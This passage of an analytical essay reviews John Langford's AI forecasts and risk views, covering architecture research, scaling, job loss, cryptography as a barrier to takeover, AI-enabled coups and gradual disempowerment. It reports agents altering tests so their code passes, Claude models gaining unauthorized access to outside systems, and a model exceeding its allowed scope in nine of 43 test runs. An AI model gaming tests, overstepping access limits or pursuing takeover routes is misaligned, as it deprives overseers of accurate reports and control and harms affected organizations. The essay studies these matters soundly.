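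Slow training was an obstacle. The original version trained 15 times more slowly than an ordinary transformer, and an improved one about four times more slowly. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (Ahn, Lamb and Langford, 2025) introduced a method that needs less computation and summarizes only the near future. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, again including Langford, then trained a transformer to predict its own next hidden state, the list of numbers it computes just before choosing a token.

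This helped a lot on puzzles. In Countdown, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy was 33.1 percent with ordinary training, 42.3 percent with the Belief State Transformer and 58.7 percent with the new design. The Belief State Transformer also began to fail on a seven-arm star, under harder conditions than in its original tests, while the new design solved nearly all the problems. But on standard language tests, a model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 59.21 percent, compared with 58.82 percent for ordinary training, and was slightly worse at predicting the next word. The clearest practical gain was speed, as the model could draft several tokens ahead and write up to 3.3 times faster.

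*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), another paper with Langford, had more success with language. An ordinary transformer passes only its chosen token back to the bottom of the network, and a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits. The new design also feeds back the top hidden state, so the network can continue a line of computation without putting it into words. Billion-parameter models with this design matched or nearly matched standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens.

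Extra computing in training offsets some of that saving. In one mix that kept the feedback stable, 22 percent of batches went through the network twice and 3 percent three times, an average of 1.28 passes. A factor of 1.5 is also tiny beside a gap that Langford put at ten thousand. His group has shown that its changes help, but not yet that they close much of that gap.

### Does scale make the shift unnecessary?

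In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford writes that a reorganization in September 2026 moved his group into Microsoft AI, whose core philosophy he describes as "scaling, and aggressively not research". He left, calling a scaling-only focus "misdirected". He accepted that bigger models predict better and that scaling has more predictable returns than research. But he cited as a counterexample an experiment at ByteDance, which suggested to him that a variant of the full-bandwidth design might match a model twice its size.

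According to Dwarkesh, the leading labs are betting on the opposing view, that models trained by reinforcement learning on millions of tasks with checkable results will learn to solve problems in general. On this view, longer contexts and more computing will then overcome any weakness in memory or learning. Results from the last few years have tended to support this view. Artzi (2026), a Cornell researcher who dislikes the trend, wrote in July that he had thought "blind scaling was just a phase" and had so far been proved wrong.

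Whether the 2023 forecast failed depends on what counts as a substantial shift. If only a replacement for the transformer counts, none has come. Yann LeCun, who once taught with Langford, sets roughly that standard. He has long argued that predicting words can't lead to human-level intelligence and that AI needs a learned model of the world that predicts in an abstract space. *Gradient-based planning for world models at longer horizons* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, presents a method for planning inside such a model. Langford's work on hidden states also uses abstract prediction, but he adds it to a transformer that still learns from text.

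A fairer test is whether a developer could have produced the ability by using GPT-4's training method with more data, parameters and computing. By that test, reinforcement learning on checkable results probably counts as a shift, since it rewards success at the task instead of human approval. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that capabilities accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared, although several changes happened at once and one of its four measures showed no acceleration. Langford might not accept this as the shift he meant. He had already included reinforcement learning in his account of GPT-4, and in the headroom post he calls o1 and R1 significant advances that handle only "relatively short range planning".

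Of the four abilities in the forecast, information gathering has advanced the most. Langford reports in his notes on programming with Claude that agents are very good at finding any particular thing in an unfamiliar codebase, which takes a person hours. Agents also sustain longer plans. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), David Rein of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, discussed a "time horizon" of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Newer models have longer time horizons.

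AI systems' decision making has improved where a program can score the result, but less where the score only approximates what people want. METR's *Notes* for March 2026 report that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that pass a benchmark's automatic tests. Langford has seen agents alter the tests so that their code passes. Dwarkesh adds that training on scored results needs a task that thousands of copies of an agent can replay from the same starting point, which nobody can arrange for an election campaign or a new business.

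Langford's forecast fits memory and skill formation better. Agents now carry information between sessions mainly in written notes, the sort of workaround he described. Practice on the job usually doesn't change the network itself. The main exception Dwarkesh gives is Cursor's code-completion model, which learns from more than 400 million requests a day but learns the same thing for everyone. Supporters of scaling answer that a long enough context could hold an employee's first six months on the job, so the network wouldn't need to change. Dwarkesh doubts that this is practical. He hopes that by the end of 2027 there will be a way to train the base model to predict as it would after a long session of work. If skill formation requires that kind of training, Langford will have been right about it, even if the network is still a transformer.

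## Which dangers from AI Langford takes seriously

Langford set out his views on the dangers of AI in the last part of *An AI Miracle Malcontent* (2023), where he complained of "quite a mess of misexpectations". He doubted that AI would kill everyone in "the next several years", thought extremely lethal drone warfare was credible in the medium term, and could imagine AI wiping out most jobs in a decade or two. He appears to have published nothing further on these dangers, and the later *Headroom for AI development* does not mention any.

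### Shared reality, drones and work

Langford worried that generative models might end "consensual reality", meaning people's agreement on basic facts. He thought people often prefer a consistent story to a true one and will rationalize heavily to keep it. Language models mirror that habit, and he believed text and video models could make it worse. He wanted society to "harden and defend objective reality" but proposed no specific measures. An undated line by Langford on the website of *Communications of the ACM* reads: "Given a choice between the right to mass-disinform and democracy, I choose democracy."

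Later evidence supports the worry. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and voters outside one may be less willing to discuss politics with a machine.

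Langford wrote that drones were already making the battlefield in Ukraine deadlier. He thought "ultralethal" drone warfare would require significant advances, but none that seemed outlandish. He recommended developing counter-drone technology and limiting the use of drones, as countries do with other weapons. By March 2025, drones were causing about 70 percent of casualties on both sides, according to a Ukrainian lawmaker quoted in the New York Times article *A Thousand Snipers in the Sky*. Humans still piloted most of them, so the figure is better evidence about drones than about AI.

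On job loss, Langford started from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge argued that each advance in automation gives such a competitive advantage that forbidding it only ensures someone else gets it first. Economists often respond to fears about automation by arguing that earlier machines created new jobs as they destroyed old ones. Langford answered with his daughter's observation that children need more and more schooling to become capable members of society. If AI systems can do almost all present jobs, most people may be unable to learn enough to be worth employing. Longer schooling is weak evidence for this, since richer countries can also afford more of it.

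Langford's time frame is about 2033 to 2043. He called the prospect "quite serious and possibly inevitable" and had no remedy. He gave *Star Trek* and the novels of Iain Banks as positive pictures of an automated society, but admitted that science fiction is far from a working proposal.

AI's ability to do paid work has since grown quickly. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent then succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for a new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. But doing a project is not the same as replacing a worker, and US unemployment that month was only 4.0 percent, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*.

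### The reply to Yudkowsky

On March 29, 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the dangerous thresholds lie, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing. He also argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about human beings, and he expected that by default it would not. In his view, an AI far smarter than people and indifferent to them would find ways to act outside computers and would use the Earth's resources, including the matter in human bodies, for its own purposes.

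People usually learn from failed attempts, but Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that nobody would survive this failure to try again. He said humanity would therefore have to succeed on "the first really critical try", and that the field doesn't meet the engineering standards for an ordinary bridge. He wanted a worldwide halt to large training runs, and thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce it.

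Langford wrote that the editorial gave the impression of a *Terminator*-style apocalypse "just around the corner". He doubted this in the short term because GPT-4 was too limited for him to imagine how it could lead to everyone's death, and because killing everyone would be suicidal for an AI. These are reasonable replies to the impression he described, but they don't answer most of Yudkowsky's argument, which gave no date and did not depend on GPT-4 being dangerous. Langford also wrote that the longer term "requires thought".

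The first reason holds only while AI systems remain too limited to cause such a catastrophe, but it has lasted longer than many people might have expected. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess, based only on Anthropic's report, was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They were relying on much the same reason as Langford more than three years after his post, for far more capable systems.

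That reason may not last much longer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive non-public data and agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If AI systems speed up the research that improves them, their remaining limits could disappear sooner than past progress would suggest.

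Langford supported his second reason by saying that GPT-4 borrowed its intelligence from the internet. But a trained model's parameters store what it has learned, so losing the internet would cut off new text without erasing its abilities. A better argument is that AI systems need people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. That dependence ends once machines can do this work, and Langford thought AI might do almost all present jobs within a decade or two. By his timetable, an AI that killed everyone might survive without them as early as 2033.

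Even before then, the risk of suicide would deter only an AI that wants to survive. Such an AI could still take control and keep people alive to run the power stations, and a person could still use an AI as a weapon.

### Cryptography as a barrier to takeover

For the longer term, Langford was also sceptical that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would suddenly take over the world. He compared the idea to *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 film in which a man with artificially enhanced intelligence moves his mind into a computer network. His argument takes up only two sentences, but with the missing steps filled in it runs roughly as follows:

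1. A sudden takeover requires seizing computers, money and weapons that other people control.
2. Cryptography protects access to these, and even a superintelligence plausibly can't break it.
3. A superintelligence would therefore have to build up power more slowly, through people and institutions.
4. The thing to watch for is "excessive concentrations of power without oversight".

The second step has a mathematical basis. A common type of encryption uses a 128-bit key, which has 2^128 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Greater intelligence helps only if there is a shortcut. Langford is right to say "plausibly", because nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use have none.

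In 2026, AI systems found shortcuts for attacking some cryptographic schemes. One of these schemes was HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers should be unable to forge. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher, with 60 hours of work and about $100,000 of computing, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. A strength of 128 bits means that an attack takes 2^128 steps. Halving it to 64 bits would leave 2^64 steps, which the imaginary machine above would finish in 18 seconds.

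HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it. The attack is good evidence that AI can find flaws that experts miss in a new scheme, but much weaker evidence that it can find them in older ciphers, which cryptographers have been trying to break for decades.

RSA is one of those older systems, but Google DeepMind's agents, guided by human experts, found weaknesses that concern 1,024-bit keys. One lets an attacker get past older protections on digital signatures, and the other makes it easier to factor such keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). The US standards agency had already ruled that keys that short could not be used for new signatures after 2013. The results matter for old equipment that still uses them, but they don't show that longer keys are unsafe.

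The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis sounds more threatening. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, a logic problem in which each condition involves at most three yes-or-no variables. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. A programmer can rewrite breaking a cipher as a 3-SAT problem, so a fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT would break most modern cryptography.

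But an algorithm can beat exponential growth and still be too slow to be practical. Whether 3-SAT has a fast algorithm is the open P versus NP question. Mathematicians have also known for decades how to factor numbers in less than exponential time, and RSA's users have responded by choosing longer keys. The refutation does more to weaken confidence in unproved claims that certain problems are hard. Many theorists had relied on this hypothesis, and cryptography relies on other claims of that kind.

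The larger weakness in Langford's argument is that an attacker rarely needs to break a cipher. The attacker can exploit a software flaw to get into a computer that has already decrypted its data, or trick or bribe an employee into giving access. Even in *The Lawnmower Man*, the hero encrypts the links out of the computer that holds the villain but misses one, and the villain escapes through it.

AI systems are getting better at this kind of attack. Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during security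 tests.

Langford could reply that this is still not a sudden takeover, because each system needs its own attack and defenders can use AI to repair flaws. Anthropic, for example, at first restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations so they could secure their software. These obstacles make an instant worldwide takeover less likely, but a superintelligence might still move faster than people could repair their systems.

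Encryption also protects whoever holds the keys. If a company lets AI agents control its accounts and they change the keys, the same encryption keeps the company out. Langford's warning about concentrated power is therefore stronger than the argument he used to reach it, since it would apply whether or not encryption can be broken.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes one way this could happen. Someone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. With capable enough AI, a leader could replace them with systems loyal only to him. A developer could also build secret loyalties into AI that a government later uses, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself. The proposed defences include checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and giving several parties access to the strongest ones. Langford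 told people to watch for this danger, but it could arrive as suddenly as the takeover he doubted, and no one would need to break a cipher.

### Treating AI like an organization

Langford wrote that organizations already give society a working notion of superhuman intelligence, and that society knows how to steer them toward useful ends. He proposed "starting with this and improving" but did not name any techniques. Courts, audits, competition law and elections are obvious candidates.

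Kuipers (2012) had already made this comparison, calling corporations artificial creatures that take part in society as intelligent agents. He thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small and that making corporations behave responsibly was the more useful task. Glen Weyl, another Microsoft researcher, went further in a November 2025 talk. The Berkman Klein Center's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports his view that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, in forms including religions, markets and democracies.

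AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says they are, but only in a limited sense. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between minds that are faster than human ones, minds that are better in quality and groups that achieve more by working together. Corporations come closest to the third. A company can divide a problem among thousands of people, but they and the regulators who watch them still think at human speed. An AI system could act many times faster than a court or an inspector. Its owner could also make thousands of copies at once, each with the same aims, whereas a company has to hire people with their own interests and consciences.

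Those people are an important check on organizations because they can resign, strike, leak documents or refuse an order. *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines companies that have automated both their workers and their management and keep gathering resources to expand forever. The essay calls this scenario "obviously weird", but such a company would have no staff to object.

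*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a less exotic version of the argument. Economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can stop serving people without any coup, because competition rewards institutions that rely less on people. For example, a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who no longer pay much tax. Langford listed mass unemployment and unchecked power as separate problems, but if this argument is right, mass unemployment would weaken the methods he hoped to use against unchecked power.

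The best reply is that overseers can use AI too. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organization's computers as part of the organization, and on that view a regulator also becomes more capable as its software improves. People can also inspect AI systems more thoroughly than any employer could inspect its staff. After the security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

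That wide search followed an earlier one, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, which had overlooked an incident from January 2026. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August, while preparing material for METR. This supports Langford's general approach, since the prospect of outside scrutiny helped expose something the company had missed. But Anthropic found them seven months after the incident, and such a delay could matter much more with a system capable of serious harm.

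### The missing question of goals

The 2023 post does not discuss whether training gives an AI the goals its makers intend, which is the central question of alignment. Yudkowsky's case depends heavily on the answer, since people would have much less to fear from an AI that reliably cared about them. Langford came closest to the question with his remark about flamebait, but that remark concerns GPT-4's politeness rather than its goals.

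One defence of the omission is that society restrains companies without first making them benevolent, and perhaps it can do the same with AI. But overseers would have to notice when a system misbehaves and be able to stop it, which is harder if the system is more capable than they are and tries to evade them.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute shows why the question matters. The institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. Its usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use, but training had not reliably taught the model to stay within the limits its testers intended.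 The four earlier incidents are harder to interpret because the models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

These failures also bear on Yudkowsky's claim about a single critical try. Nobody died, and developers can learn from them. But a lesson from a system too weak to escape correction may not apply to one strong enough to escape it.

Langford's trust in institutions puts him fairly close to people who regard AI as a "normal technology". *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a leading machine learning conference, defends that view, barring a discontinuity such as AI beginning to improve itself. But Langford took Vinge's essay seriously and could imagine AI leaving most people without useful work, which goes well beyond the effects of a normal technology.

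Like some who do expect a sudden takeover, Langford expected AI to need new algorithms. *Foom & Doom 1*, which defends the possibility of such a takeover, disputes the view that language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, and estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance hold it. Langford later argued that far more efficient learning is possible. If someone found such a method, the computers that companies already own might suddenly support much more capable systems. Langford presents this as a research opportunity and has not explained how it fits with his doubts about a sudden takeover.
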